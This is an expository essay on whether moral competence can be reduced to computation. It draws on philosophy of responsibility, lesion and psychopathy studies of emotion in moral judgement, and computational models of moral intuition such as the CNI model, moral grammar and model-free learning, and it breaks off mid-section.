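# Can Responsible Agency Be Computed? Moral Intuition, Emotion and Formal Checks on Moral Judgement

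## Responsible agency, moral intuition and what it would mean to compute them

An agent has responsible agency if others can fittingly praise it, blame it or ask it to answer for what it does. Ordinary adults have responsible agency. Infants, other animals and hospital equipment are generally thought to lack it, though any of them can cause harm. Philosophers have long disagreed about which ability responsible agency requires, and the disagreement now matters in practice because software can discuss moral problems fluently. Some philosophers and scientists hold that the ability is a computation that either a brain or a machine could run. Others hold that it rests on feeling, on intuition or on the needs of a living body.

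An invented case illustrates most of what is in dispute. A ward rule tells nurses to give every patient recovering from surgery a fixed dose of an opioid painkiller every four hours. A nurse finds one of these patients hard to wake and breathing slowly. She rings her supervisor, who tells her to follow the rule. She already knows that she must not give the dose, and only then works out why. Opioids slow breathing, so another dose could kill this patient, and the rule's purpose of sparing patients suffering is no reason to follow it here. She withholds the dose and sends for a doctor.

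Her first reaction is a *moral intuition*, a moral judgement that comes to mind without conscious inference. It probably came with *affect*, meaning emotion and feeling, including the bodily signals that mark an option as good or bad. Intuition and affect are easy to confuse because they often occur together, but an intuition doesn't require feeling by definition, so a judgement could be quick and unemotional.

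A nurse who acts on an intuition is still a responsible agent. Most human action is unreflective, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility*, and people still answer for much of it. In a case by the philosophers Samuel Murray and Manuel Vargas, Randy promises to buy bourbon on his way to work, but gets absorbed in thinking about a paper and goes past the shop. He seems to owe an apology, even though he never decided to break the promise.

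### What a responsible agent must be able to do

The question here is what the nurse has, and a faulty pump lacks, that would make it fitting to blame her if she had given the dose. This sense of "responsible" differs from two others. The nurse is "responsible" for the ward tonight because its care is her duty, and a pump could be "responsible" for a death because it caused one.

One answer from the 1970s was that people are responsible for actions that express what they deep down want or value. Susan Wolf (1987), in *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, argued that this was incomplete, using a story that Faraci and Shoemaker (2010) quote at length in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*. JoJo is the favourite son of a sadistic dictator. He spends his childhood at his father's side, takes him as a model and grows up to send people to prison, torture or death on a whim.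 Nobody forces him, and on reflection he wants to be this sort of person. His actions come from his will, which comes from his deepest values, so he meets the conditions of this "deep self" account. Wolf still doubts that he is responsible, because with that upbringing he could not help being wrong about what matters. She therefore adds the condition that the deep self must be sane, a term she takes from criminal law, where it means able to know right from wrong.

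Williams (2017), in *Responsibility, Rationality and Judgment*, points out an awkward consequence of Wolf's condition. People with less moral ability will act badly more often, so the people whom others most need to hold responsible would be less responsible. He also doubts that anyone can measure this ability. Even a thoroughly socialised racist might feel the pull of some argument from fairness or compassion, and then it is hard to say that he "could not" have seen better.

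R. Jay Wallace, in *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994), starts instead with the person who blames, and asks when blame would be fair. According to *Feeling Good*, a review of the book in First Things, he ascribes to moral agents "general powers of reflective self-control". On his view, blame belongs to relationships in which people exchange criticism and justification, so it is reasonable only towards someone who could take part in that exchange. T. M. Scanlon and Matthew Talbert, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, think that even a person with no moral understanding is open to blame, provided he has broader rational abilities. They require less than Wolf or Wallace, but they still require an ability to handle reasons.

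In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza give the most detailed account of what such an ability might be. They call it *reasons-responsiveness*, which requires that the process producing an action could have produced a different one if there had been sufficient reason for it. They apply this test to the psychological process, which they call the mechanism, and leave aside whether the whole person could have done otherwise. To see why, suppose the supervisor had been waiting behind the door, ready to force the nurse to withhold the dose if she wavered. She could not have given the dose, but she withheld it for her own reasons, so the credit still seems to be hers.

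Fischer and Ravizza require the mechanism to be moderately responsive to reasons. It must be *receptive* to reasons in an understandable pattern that includes some moral ones, but it need only be weakly *reactive*, that is, able to act on some sufficient reason to do otherwise. They think that a mechanism that can react to one incentive can react to any. If the mechanism had to recognise and act on every sufficient reason, most ordinary wrongdoers would escape blame, since they ignore such reasons all the time. If responding to one possible reason were enough, the standard would admit people whose responses make no sense, such as someone who would refuse a basketball ticket at a thousand dollars but buy it at two thousand. Several critics have objected to the lower standard for acting on reasons than for recognising them. Applying the test to the nurse means asking whether she would have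 given the dose to a patient who was awake and breathing well, and whether she would have changed her mind if the supervisor had explained that the chart was wrong and the syringe held an antidote.

These accounts all require *normative competence*, which Seth Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026), defines as the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons. Moral competence is the part of it that concerns moral reasons. Lazar divides the ability into *analytical competence*, which is knowing which action the reasons support, and *practical competence*, which is being disposed to take that action. A frightened nurse might know that she should withhold a dose and give it anyway. Another might reliably refuse to give harmful doses but be very bad at explaining which facts counted and why. Lazar's distinction is similar to Fischer and Ravizza's between receptivity and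 reactivity. It is even closer to the one between cognitive and volitional capacities in Brink and Nelkin's *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility* (2013), though Brink and Nelkin insist that the two matter equally. Lazar's tests of AI systems have so far dealt mostly with analytical competence.

### Algorithms, computable functions and language models

An *algorithm* is a finite list of instructions so exact that someone could follow them without knowing what they are for. Long division is an example. In mathematics, a *function* pairs each input with exactly one output. A function is *computable* if a single algorithm, given any of its inputs, stops after finitely many steps with the right output. Some functions are not computable. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever.

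Any function over a finite set of cases is computable, though, because an algorithm can look up each case in a table of right answers. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 yes-or-no facts settle everything that matters about a decision on the ward. The table would then need 2⁴⁰ rows, or about 1.1 trillion. With 300 such facts it would need about 2 × 10⁹⁰ rows, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. The function would still be computable, but nobody could build the table. A computable function is *tractable* if some algorithm can compute it within realistic limits of time and memory, and a cleverer algorithm than the table might compute this one in a second. This example also assumes that each case has one right answer and that somebody knows it.

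A *language model* is a program that takes in text and gives a probability for each word or piece of a word that could come next. Its output depends on adjustable numbers, often billions of them. Developers run the program on huge amounts of text and adjust these numbers to make the actual next word more probable. To write a reply, the program picks a word according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Further training shapes the kind of reply it gives. Lazar thinks that models clearly pick up some deep moral understanding just from learning to predict text. He finds it puzzling that they learn good moral reasoning from material that also contains so much bad moral reasoning.

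Every step in this process is arithmetic, so whatever a language model does, it does by computation. But no programmer wrote the instructions it uses to sort one moral case from another; the procedure is contained in the numbers. Being computable is therefore different from being *codifiable*. A body of judgement is codifiable if people could write it down as a finite set of principles and then apply them. Lazar doubts that anyone could do that for capable AI agents, or for humans, because the number of possible situations explodes. His doubt is about lists of rules, so it leaves open whether another kind of program could handle those situations.

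### Three meanings of "reducible to computation"

With these terms in hand, the statement that moral competence reduces to computation turns out to be three statements.

The weakest is the *same-verdicts claim*, that some program would give the verdicts that a competent person gives. Even this needs careful wording, because competent people disagree. Lazar's group assesses whether a response is well reasoned and falls within a socially acceptable range, without assuming that moral dilemmas have objectively right answers. A sensible version of the claim would likewise require a program to stay within that range rather than match one person case by case.

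The much bolder *sufficiency claim* holds that running the right program is enough to have the competence. The imaginary table shows the gap between the two claims. Its entry for the patient who is breathing slowly would be to withhold the dose, but nothing in the table connects slow breathing with danger, or danger with a reason to stop. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar make a related complaint about existing tests of language models, which mainly check whether a model's answers agree with human judgements and so may miss the reasoning behind those answers. MINT Research Lab's *Alignment is normative competence in action* lists what Lazar's group looks for instead: noticing the features that matter, connecting them with reasons, turning the reasons into a verdict, and reaching judgements that fit together.

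A better program than the table might do all of that, but philosophers disagree about whether it would then have the competence or only imitate it well. *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (Behdadi and Munthe, 2020) surveys the debate. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders require only that a moral agent interact with its surroundings, change its own states without immediate outside influence, and adapt the way it does so in response to what happens. None of these conditions refers to a mind, so the right sort of behaviour is enough. Deborah Johnson requires that the agent's own desires and beliefs cause the action. She denies that computers have any, so for her no amount of good behaviour would make a program a moral agent.

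The *tractability claim* adds that some program could do the job within real limits of time and memory. The nurse had perhaps a minute, so a program that needed a century to reach her verdict would be useless on the ward. Its slowness would not show, however, that moral judgement is something other than computation. Nor would speed establish sufficiency, since a fast program might still be little more than a lookup table.

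All three claims can concern analytical competence, practical competence or both. A program that prints "withhold the dose" has delivered a verdict. If the program also controls the pump, its practical competence depends on whether the pump stops.

### Three strengths of the biological claim

The opposing camp also defends more than one position. The mildest is the *origin claim* that humans happen to acquire moral competence through affect. For example, the nurse may have been upset by other children's crying when she was small, and learned from this that hurting people is bad. The stronger *knowledge claim* holds that no agent can know moral truths without affect. The strongest, the *constitutive claim*, holds that affect is part of moral competence, not just a cause of it in humans. On this last view, a being that gave perfect moral verdicts but felt nothing would lack part of moral competence,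 no matter what it had learned or how.

Evidence for the origin claim gives little support to the other two. In a lecture published on the Tanner Lectures site (2024), Barbara Herman compares moral competence to the ability to read. Nearly everyone can learn to read, and adults are expected to be able to, but evolution need not have selected for reading. Some children learn the alphabet from a song, but they do not need the song to read, and other children learn without it. If moral competence is like reading, how humans acquire it may tell us little about what it consists in.

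The knowledge claim needs evidence about agents in general, not only humans. If people who lost their feelings also lost the ability to tell right from wrong, that would be good evidence that human moral knowledge depends on affect, but it would not rule out a differently built agent reaching the same knowledge another way. Some philosophers try to support the general claim by argument. Behdadi and Munthe describe the view that nobody can competently assess a moral situation without empathy, moral emotion and a conscious grasp of values. Anyone who holds this view needs to explain which fact about the slow-breathing patient an unfeeling observer would be bound to miss.

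Even a proof that moral knowledge always requires affect would not establish the constitutive claim, because a thing can be necessary for an ability without being part of it. Humans need oxygen to do arithmetic, for example, but oxygen is not part of arithmetic. A defender of the constitutive claim also has to say what feeling contributes once the knowledge is in place. It might contribute concern for the patient. If the nurse withheld the dose only on the basis of a correct calculation, someone might say that she knew the right answer but did not grasp why it mattered. On that view, affect belongs to practical competence or to the deeper kind of understanding, and an agent without feelings could still know moral truths. So the constitutive claim does not automatically imply the knowledge claim. Whether it does depends on which part of the competence affect is supposed to belong to.

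Lazar asks whether moral competence in an AI system without *sentience*, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, would be a counterexample to sentimentalism, the family of theories that ground moral judgement in feeling. The answer differs for each of the three claims. Such a system would not count against the origin claim, which is about humans. It would refute the knowledge claim if observers could establish that it knew moral truths and had no affect. A defender of the constitutive claim could accept all of the system's verdicts and still deny that it was morally competent, and the dispute would then be about what moral competence is.

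Lazar also raises the opposite possibility, that a model's moral judgements might depend on internal circuits that function like emotions, and asks whether this would support sentimentalism. The constitutive claim, that affect is part of moral competence, rules out moral competence in machines only with the further premise that no program could have affect.

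## What brain injury and psychopathy show about emotion in moral judgement

If moral judgement depends on affect, people who have lost much of their capacity for emotion should judge some cases differently. Researchers have tested this in patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain that people need to generate normal emotions. They have also tested it in people with psychopathy, a personality disorder whose signs include shallow emotion, little guilt or empathy, and antisocial behaviour. Studying these groups can also help show whether people can have analytical competence (knowing what the reasons support) without practical competence (being disposed to act on that knowledge).

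### Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex

The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied patients whose lives fell apart after damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, although they remained intelligent and could state social rules. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), he proposed the *somatic marker hypothesis* to explain their trouble. On this account, the brain learns to associate kinds of situation with the bodily states that accompanied them, such as a racing heart. When a similar option comes up, the brain partly recreates that state, and the feeling marks the option as good or bad before the person has finished reasoning about it. Damasio gave the ventromedial prefrontal cortex a central part in this process. A patient with damage there could still work out the results of each option but would not feel warned off any of them.

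Suppose such a patient could save five strangers by killing one with his own hands. On Damasio's hypothesis, he should still see that five deaths are worse than one, but the thought of killing should repel him less. Koenigs, Young and colleagues, including Damasio, tested this in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007). They studied six patients who had suffered damage to both sides of the region as adults, four from a burst aneurysm and two from tumour surgery. They compared these patients with 12 healthy people and 12 people whose brain damage had spared the areas thought to matter for emotion.

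All six patients had abnormal skin-conductance responses to disturbing pictures. Skin conductance rises with sweating, which increases with emotional arousal. A neuropsychologist who did not know the hypotheses rated five of the patients as severely impaired in empathy, embarrassment and guilt, and the sixth as mildly to moderately impaired. Their general intelligence was normal, though two had poor memory scores and one scored outside the normal range on two tests of mental control.

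All participants answered questions about 50 scenarios. Eighteen had no moral content. Eleven described "impersonal" harms, such as turning a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. The other 21 described "personal" harms, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar. A separate group of ten people rated the personal actions as much more emotional, averaging 5.9 on a seven-point scale, against 3.0 for the impersonal ones. Psychologists call accepting the sacrifice a *utilitarian* response, because utilitarianism judges actions by everyone's total wellbeing. They call refusing a *deontological* response, because it obeys a norm such as the one against killing.

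The patients answered like everyone else on the non-moral and impersonal scenarios. On the personal ones, their odds of endorsing the harmful act were 2.8 times those of the healthy group and 3.3 times those of the group with other brain damage. Koenigs and colleagues classed eight of the personal scenarios as "low-conflict" because the comparison participants almost all agreed about them. In one, the choice was whether to abandon a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. Every patient rejected the harmful act in all eight.

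The remaining 13 were "high-conflict", such as smothering a baby to save a number of people. The odds ratios rose to 4.7 and 5.4, and a larger share of the patients than of either comparison group endorsed the act in all 13. If 40% of healthy people endorsed some sacrifice (an invented figure), an odds ratio of 4.7 would mean that about 76% of patients did.

The study had only six patients, and their difference from the healthy group on the high-conflict scenarios barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. But later studies have found the same pattern. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a review of lesion studies, describes it in several studies and adds that the patients decide faster and show weaker skin-conductance responses. Patil and Silani (2014), in *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian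 moral judgments in trait alexithymia*, cite similar answers from people with traumatic frontal injuries and from people with a form of dementia that affects the frontal lobes.

The low-conflict result is at least as informative as the high-conflict one. Raters had found those eight scenarios just as emotional as the other 13, yet patients with badly impaired guilt and empathy still gave the normal answer. So an adult doesn't need normal social emotions to judge that abandoning a baby for convenience is wrong. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on explicit norms they still knew, one in favour of helping more people and another against harming anyone. Both norms condemn abandoning the baby, but they conflict when the choice is whether to smother a baby to save many people. In that case, most people's aversion to the act helps determine their answer.

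It is less certain that a lack of emotion explains these patients' judgements. In another experiment, patients with this damage turned down unfair offers of money more often than other people did, which Koenigs and colleagues attributed to poorly controlled anger. The damage therefore disturbs emotion without abolishing it, and it also disturbs other abilities. According to the review of lesion studies, these patients tend to judge an act by its outcome and neglect the intention behind it, so they misjudge accidents and failed attempts to do harm. The review links this to a wider difficulty with anything they aren't currently perceiving, including future effects and other people's intentions. Perhaps patients endorse pushing a man off a bridge partly because they don't vividly imagine his fall.

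*Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* reports that patients with damage to the hippocampus, which people need for memory and for imagining scenes, endorsed high-conflict personal sacrifices less often than healthy people did. If poor imagination alone led to utilitarian answers, these patients should have endorsed such sacrifices more often. Emotion is still the better explanation for the prefrontal patients' answers, although neglecting intentions looks like a separate failure to notice something that matters morally.

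### Injuries in childhood

All six of Koenigs's patients had learned moral rules before they were injured. Anderson and colleagues reported in 1999 on two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. Like patients injured later, they behaved badly towards other people despite normal basic cognitive abilities, but they also reasoned poorly about social and moral problems, which the other patients did not. Taber-Thomas and colleagues (2014) found that people injured while growing up were more likely than others to approve of breaking moral rules or hurting someone for their own benefit. Patients injured as adults rejected such acts at normal rates.

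This contrast is the best support so far for the origin claim, that humans acquire moral competence through affect. Adults who lose their emotional responses seem to keep most of their analytical competence, but children who never have those responses may not develop it properly. However, very few people have such injuries, and Anderson's two patients also responded abnormally to the prospect of punishment. They may have missed out on moral learning because they felt too little for others, or because correction had little effect on them.

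### Greene's dual-process theory

The usual explanation of the results in adults comes from the psychologist Joshua Greene. As Gawronski and Ng (2024) describe it in *Beyond Trolleyology*, Greene's *dual-process theory* traces deontological judgements to automatic emotional reactions against causing harm, and utilitarian judgements to deliberate weighing of costs and benefits. Pushing a man off a bridge involves direct contact and sets off a stronger reaction than pulling a lever to divert a trolley, so people more often make the utilitarian judgement in the lever case. Brain damage that dulls the reaction should also make utilitarian judgements more common, but only in cases where most people would react strongly. Greene also uses the theory to argue about when people should distrust their intuitions.

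The theory explains the patients' answers well, but other evidence for it is mixed. Some experiments found that time pressure makes utilitarian answers rarer, or that a distracting mental task makes them slower, as expected if they take effort. Gawronski and Ng point out that many other experiments do not fit this pattern, and that researchers in the field have tended not to cite them. The patient study is also disputed. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of the theory, mentions an argument that the study undermines the theory, because the injuries affected a region to which Greene had attributed utilitarian decisions and so should have made such decisions less common. This argument challenges where Greene located the two processes in the brain more than the idea that there are two. Koenigs and colleagues themselves thought their results fitted a combination of intuitive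 and deliberate processes.

### Whether psychopaths know right from wrong

People with psychopathy often do terrible things without remorse. They might fail to understand that these things are wrong, which would be a defect of analytical competence, or they might understand and not care, which would be a defect of practical competence.

Psychologists have tried to tell which it is by using the difference between moral and conventional wrongs. Hitting a classmate is a moral wrong, and talking in class is a breach of convention. Most people, including young children, think talking would be fine if the teacher allowed it but hitting would still be wrong. In an influential 1995 study, James Blair tested whether patients in psychiatric hospitals made this distinction. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* reports that those with a legal classification of psychopathic disorder struggled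 to tell the two kinds of wrong apart. They treated breaches of convention as if they were moral wrongs, although Blair had expected the reverse. They also mentioned the victim's welfare less often when explaining why an act was wrong.

If this result is right, psychopaths know which acts are forbidden but do not connect those acts with the reasons against them. But patients who hope for release have a motive to condemn everything. Aharoni and colleagues (2012) therefore gave 109 prisoners a version of the test that told them how many of the acts were moral wrongs, so they could not do well by condemning everything. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners sorted the acts, but intelligence and some psychopathic traits did. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong. However, a prisoner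 could pass this test just by knowing what other people consider wrong.

In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, Cima and colleagues (2010) drew a bolder conclusion. They gave moral dilemmas to psychopathic offenders, other offenders and healthy people. All three groups judged personal harms less permissible than impersonal ones, and the psychopaths' pattern of answers matched the others'. Cima and colleagues inferred that such judgements do not require normal emotional processes, and that psychopaths lack concern about what they know. On this view, psychopaths have analytical competence but lack practical competence.

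That inference goes further than the data. Finding no difference between small groups is weak evidence that none exists, and psychopaths have reduced emotions rather than none. Results also differ between studies. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues, 2013) lists four earlier studies, including Cima's, in which psychopathy made no difference to decisions about dilemmas, and three in which it was associated with more utilitarian answers. *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites a meta-analysis by Marshall and colleagues that found only a small relationship between psychopathic traits and unusual moral judgement. If psychopaths had no grasp of right and wrong, one would expect a much larger relationship.

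The title of Tassy's paper indicates that the effect may depend on the question. Psychopathic traits affected people's answers to "would you do it?", which calls for a choice, but not their judgements of whether an action is acceptable. This fits Cima's view that the defect is mainly practical. The distinction also affects how to read the patient study, because Koenigs and colleagues asked "Would you … in order to …?" Their title refers to moral judgements, but they recorded something closer to people's predictions of what they would do. Predicting what one would do about a runaway boxcar is different from acting, so practical competence remains largely untested in these patients.

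### The CNI model

Questions about sacrificing one person to save several have a more basic flaw, which is that a high rate of utilitarian answers can have different causes. People who accept the sacrifice might care a great deal about saving lives, or care little about the norm against killing. They might also just be more willing than others to act, because the utilitarian option in these dilemmas is nearly always to do something and the deontological option is to do nothing.

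Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues (2017), in *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas*, introduced a model with three parameters, each between 0 and 1, to separate these causes. *C* measures sensitivity to consequences, *N* measures sensitivity to moral norms, and *I* measures a general preference for inaction. Estimating them requires answers to four versions of each dilemma, which differ in whether a norm forbids or requires the action and whether the action does more good than harm.

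In one example, the participant is the director of a hospital where a student has caught a contagious virus. In two of the four versions, giving her a drug would stop the virus from spreading, but she has an immune deficiency and the side effects would kill her, so a norm forbids giving it. The benefits outweigh the harms if the virus kills old people and children, but not if it only causes stomach cramps. In the other two versions, the student will die unless the director sends her home for treatment, so a norm requires action, but moving her risks spreading the virus. The benefits of moving her outweigh the harms only if the virus is mild.

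To calculate the chance that someone chooses to act, the model goes through three steps. With probability C, the consequences decide the answer. If they don't, the norm decides it with probability N. If neither does, the person chooses inaction with probability I and action otherwise. Where a norm forbids an action whose benefits exceed its costs, there are two ways to end up acting. Either the consequences decide, or neither the consequences nor the norm decides and the person leans towards action. Hence

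p(action) = C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I).

With the invented values C = 0.3, N = 0.5 and I = 0.5, the chance of acting is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.475. If N falls to 0.1, the chance rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.615. With the other values unchanged, lowering I to 0.1 or raising C to about 0.487 would have the same effect. Someone who saw only this kind of dilemma could not tell whether the increase came from disregard for norms, eagerness to act or greater concern for lives.

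The other three versions separate them. The table gives the chance of acting in each version, with the same invented values.

| Person | Norm forbids, benefits greater | Norm forbids, benefits smaller | Norm requires, benefits greater | Norm requires, benefits smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.475 | 0.175 | 0.825 | 0.525 |
| N falls to 0.1 | 0.615 | 0.315 | 0.685 | 0.385 |
| I falls to 0.1 | 0.615 | 0.315 | 0.965 | 0.665 |
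| C rises to 0.487 | 0.615 | 0.128 | 0.872 | 0.385 |

A lower N makes a person less likely to act when a norm requires action, because norms influence him less, whether they require or forbid an action. A lower I makes him more likely to act in every kind of case. Of these three changes, only a higher C makes him less likely to do something forbidden that has little benefit.

Koenigs's low-conflict scenarios, such as abandoning the baby, resemble the table's second column. If the patients had simply stopped responding to norms, or become more willing to act, the model would predict more endorsements there, but there were none. This is only weak evidence against both explanations, because hardly anyone endorses such acts for any reason, and Koenigs's team did not design the scenarios with this model in mind.

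Gawronski and Ng provide direct evidence on psychopathy by combining the studies that measured psychopathic traits alongside the three parameters. Psychopathy correlated negatively with N (−0.45) and, more weakly, with C (−0.15) and I (−0.16). So the utilitarian answers that people high in psychopathy gave in earlier studies probably did not come from greater concern for the greater number. But the participants were mostly online workers and students who filled in questionnaires, and diagnosed offenders might differ.

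One of these studies asked some participants what they themselves found acceptable and others what society would accept. People high in psychopathy were less sensitive to norms under both questions, so they seem to be somewhat worse at knowing what others consider wrong, as well as less inclined to agree with it. This is evidence against the view that psychopaths know moral norms as well as anyone and only lack concern for them. Other results show that people with more empathic concern had a higher N, the norm parameter, but no reliable difference in C or I. In two experiments that paid participants, or a charity, for correctly predicted coin tosses, people with a lower N were more likely to report suspiciously good results.

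The model also raises a problem for Greene's theory. If deontological judgements come from automatic emotion, thinking harder should not strengthen them. In Gawronski and Ng's meta-analysis, people who reflected more were slightly more sensitive to consequences (a correlation of 0.08) and to norms (0.12). Both effects are small, but the second goes against what Greene's theory predicts. Happiness lowered sensitivity to norms, though, so emotion probably does affect it somehow. Gawronski and Ng suggest that people may respond to a norm either by thinking about the immediate harm or by imagining how bad they would feel about breaking it.

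Gawronski helped to create the model, and other psychologists are less convinced by it. *Consequences, norms, and inaction* (Baron and Goodwin, 2020) criticises it partly because it depends on "perverse" answers, meaning answers that go against both the norm and the consequences. Gawronski and Ng dislike the word but concede that the model can't estimate I reliably from someone who never gives such an answer. I is also the least stable of the three parameters, with a correlation of only 0.41 between tests a month apart, against 0.81 for C and 0.84 for N. The model also depends on the assumption that people respond equally to norms that forbid and norms that require, which may be false. These problems cast more doubt on small differences in I than on the large association between psychopathy and N.

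### What these results imply for the biological claim

The patient studies give fairly good evidence that emotion plays a causal role in some human moral judgements. The patients' answers changed where the somatic marker hypothesis would suggest, and people with damage elsewhere in the brain answered normally. The evidence from psychopathy is weaker on this point because it is correlational. Psychopaths differ from other people in many ways besides emotion, usually since childhood.

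None of this establishes the knowledge claim, that no agent could know moral truths without affect. Patients injured as adults kept a good deal of moral knowledge after losing much of their social emotion. Cases of injury in infancy show at most that humans need affect to acquire such knowledge. The patients' unusual answers also may not have been mistakes. Some utilitarians would say that the patients judged the high-conflict dilemmas better than the healthy participants did.

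The constitutive claim is even harder to establish. An injury that changes a person's judgements might have destroyed part of his moral competence or cut off something that the competence relies on, and his answers would be the same either way. A defender of the claim can say that the patients are less competent even on the eight scenarios where they answered normally, because they no longer feel why abandoning a baby is wrong.

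## Models that treat moral intuition as computation

Studies of brain injuries can show that emotion affects some moral judgements, but not how a healthy person who hears about a runaway trolley comes to think it would be wrong to push a man in front of it. Usually the thought comes without conscious reasoning. If such intuitions do not come from computation, a program that reasons about ethics lacks the main source of human moral judgement. Several psychologists have tried to specify what the mind computes when it produces an intuition, and some of their models are precise enough to test.

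### Haidt's social intuitionist model

Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, proposed that people usually make moral judgements by intuition and then reason to defend them. Psychologists had previously assumed that people mostly reach these judgements by reasoning. Haidt called his model *social intuitionist* because he thought that reasons have most of their effect between people. Someone who argues that a war is unjust may give her listener a new intuition without changing her own mind. Haidt allowed that people sometimes reason their way to a judgement against their first reaction, but he thought this was rare. Fine, in *Is the Emotional Dog Wagging Its Rational Tail, or Chasing It?*, objects that reasoning can also shape intuitions, for example when people who want to avoid prejudice learn to interrupt a stereotyped reaction.

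Haidt's best-known evidence comes from an unpublished study that he and two colleagues ran in 2000. They interviewed 31 students about acts that seem wrong but harmless. In one story, Julie and Mark, who are brother and sister, decide to sleep together once. They use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. 20% of the students said this was all right. The interviewer then argued against the others' reasons, for instance by reminding those worried about inbreeding that the pair had used contraception. By the end, 32% said it was all right. The rest still thought it was wrong, often while admitting that they couldn't explain why. Haidt calls this *moral dumbfounding*.

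Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students did have reasons and that the interviewer had pressed them to stop stating those reasons. They asked 24 other students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. These students readily believed that the siblings would keep the secret (83 on average), but not that the relationship would stay unharmed (25) or that there would be no bad consequences (20).

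Royzman and colleagues then ran a similar interview with 28 students, of whom 21 disapproved of the siblings. The interviewer insisted that no harm had occurred or would occur. Nobody changed their verdict, but the average number of reasons that the disapproving students picked from a list fell from about two to 0.3. Fifteen of them at some point chose the statement that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong, which made them dumbfounded by Haidt's standard. But all 21 still did not believe that the siblings would escape bad consequences. When the experimenters pointed out this inconsistency, most said that they had felt pressured, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if there were no harm. Many had also dropped reasons that the interviewer's argument did not rule out, such as that the act could have done harm. That kind of risk can make an act wrong even when nobody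 gets hurt, as with drunk driving.

In a third study, only 14 of 53 students believed both that the siblings' act was harmless and that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of these 14 had disapproved of the siblings. After interviews, only one still held a personal judgement that conflicted with his other stated views. Disgust did not explain the disapproval well either, because it stopped predicting disapproval once the researchers accounted for whether students believed the relationship would survive unharmed.

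This is a strong objection to treating the interviews as proof that people lack reasons for their judgements, but a weaker one to Haidt's claim about the order of events, since a student may expect harm only because she already senses that the act is wrong. *Moral Dumbfounding*, a set of online teaching notes, describes an experiment in which a distracting mental task increased dumbfounding without changing people's judgements. Finding reasons therefore seems to take effort that the judgement does not need. But an effortless judgement may still come from a complicated unconscious process. English speakers, for example, can tell at once that "she has gone yesterday" sounds wrong, though most could not state the rule it breaks.

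### Mikhail's moral grammar

In *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011), the legal scholar John Mikhail builds on this comparison with language. He argues that people have a *moral grammar*, a set of unconscious rules that they apply to a mental diagram of an act. To build the diagram, the mind puts events in order of time, works out which caused which and marks some effects as good or bad. It then infers which effects the agent intended as a goal or a means and which were side effects. The mind applies the rules only once the diagram is complete. One example is the rule against battery, which is deliberately touching someone without their consent.

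The diagram could explain why most people accept diverting a trolley onto a side track where it will kill one person instead of five (the switch case), but few accept throwing a man in front of it (the push case). In the push diagram, the agent throws the man, his body slows the trolley, and so the five survive. The attack on the man is a link in this chain, so it is a means of saving the five. In the switch diagram, the agent turns the switch, the trolley changes track, and so the five survive. The death of the person on the side track is on a separate branch, and turning the switch would have saved the five even if the side track had been empty. Mikhail's rules forbid harm used as a means but can permit harm that is a side effect, which is roughly the traditional doctrine of double effect.

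According to Cushman (2013), experiments have repeatedly found that people judge a harm more severely when it is a means than when it is a side effect. They have also found that people object more when the agent uses his own bodily force on the victim. The distinction between means and side effects does not explain the second result, so it can be only part of what people compute.

Mikhail also suspects that much of the moral grammar is innate, as the linguist Noam Chomsky holds for the grammar of language. Language models have weakened that comparison. In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), Chai and Railton point out that these models learned to write fluently from statistical patterns in text, without built-in grammatical rules. They add that children learn language very differently, so the models' success does not settle how humans learn it. People might still learn moral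 rules from experience.

If Mikhail is right, part of moral judgement can be codified even though the people who make the judgements could not state the principles unaided. The rules would take up a page or two. Most of the difficulty would be in turning a story into the diagram, which requires background knowledge, such as that people do not normally consent to being thrown off bridges.

### Aversions learned from punishment

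Cushman explains the trolley cases by what people have learned to value. He borrows from *reinforcement learning*, the branch of machine learning that studies how agents learn from reward and punishment. An agent using a *model-based* method learns what leads to what, imagines the results of its options and picks the best. An agent using a *model-free* method only stores a number for each action in each kind of situation, reflecting how well that action has turned out before, and picks the action with the highest number. Model-based planning is flexible, but the computation it needs grows quickly with the number of possible actions and results. Looking up a stored number takes little computation, which may be how people judge many situations in a moment.

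Let Q be the number stored for an action. After each attempt, a simple model-free learner updates it by the rule

Q ← Q + α(r − Q),

where r is the reward or punishment that followed, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of learning. The difference r − Q is the *prediction error*, meaning how far the result was from what the learner expected.

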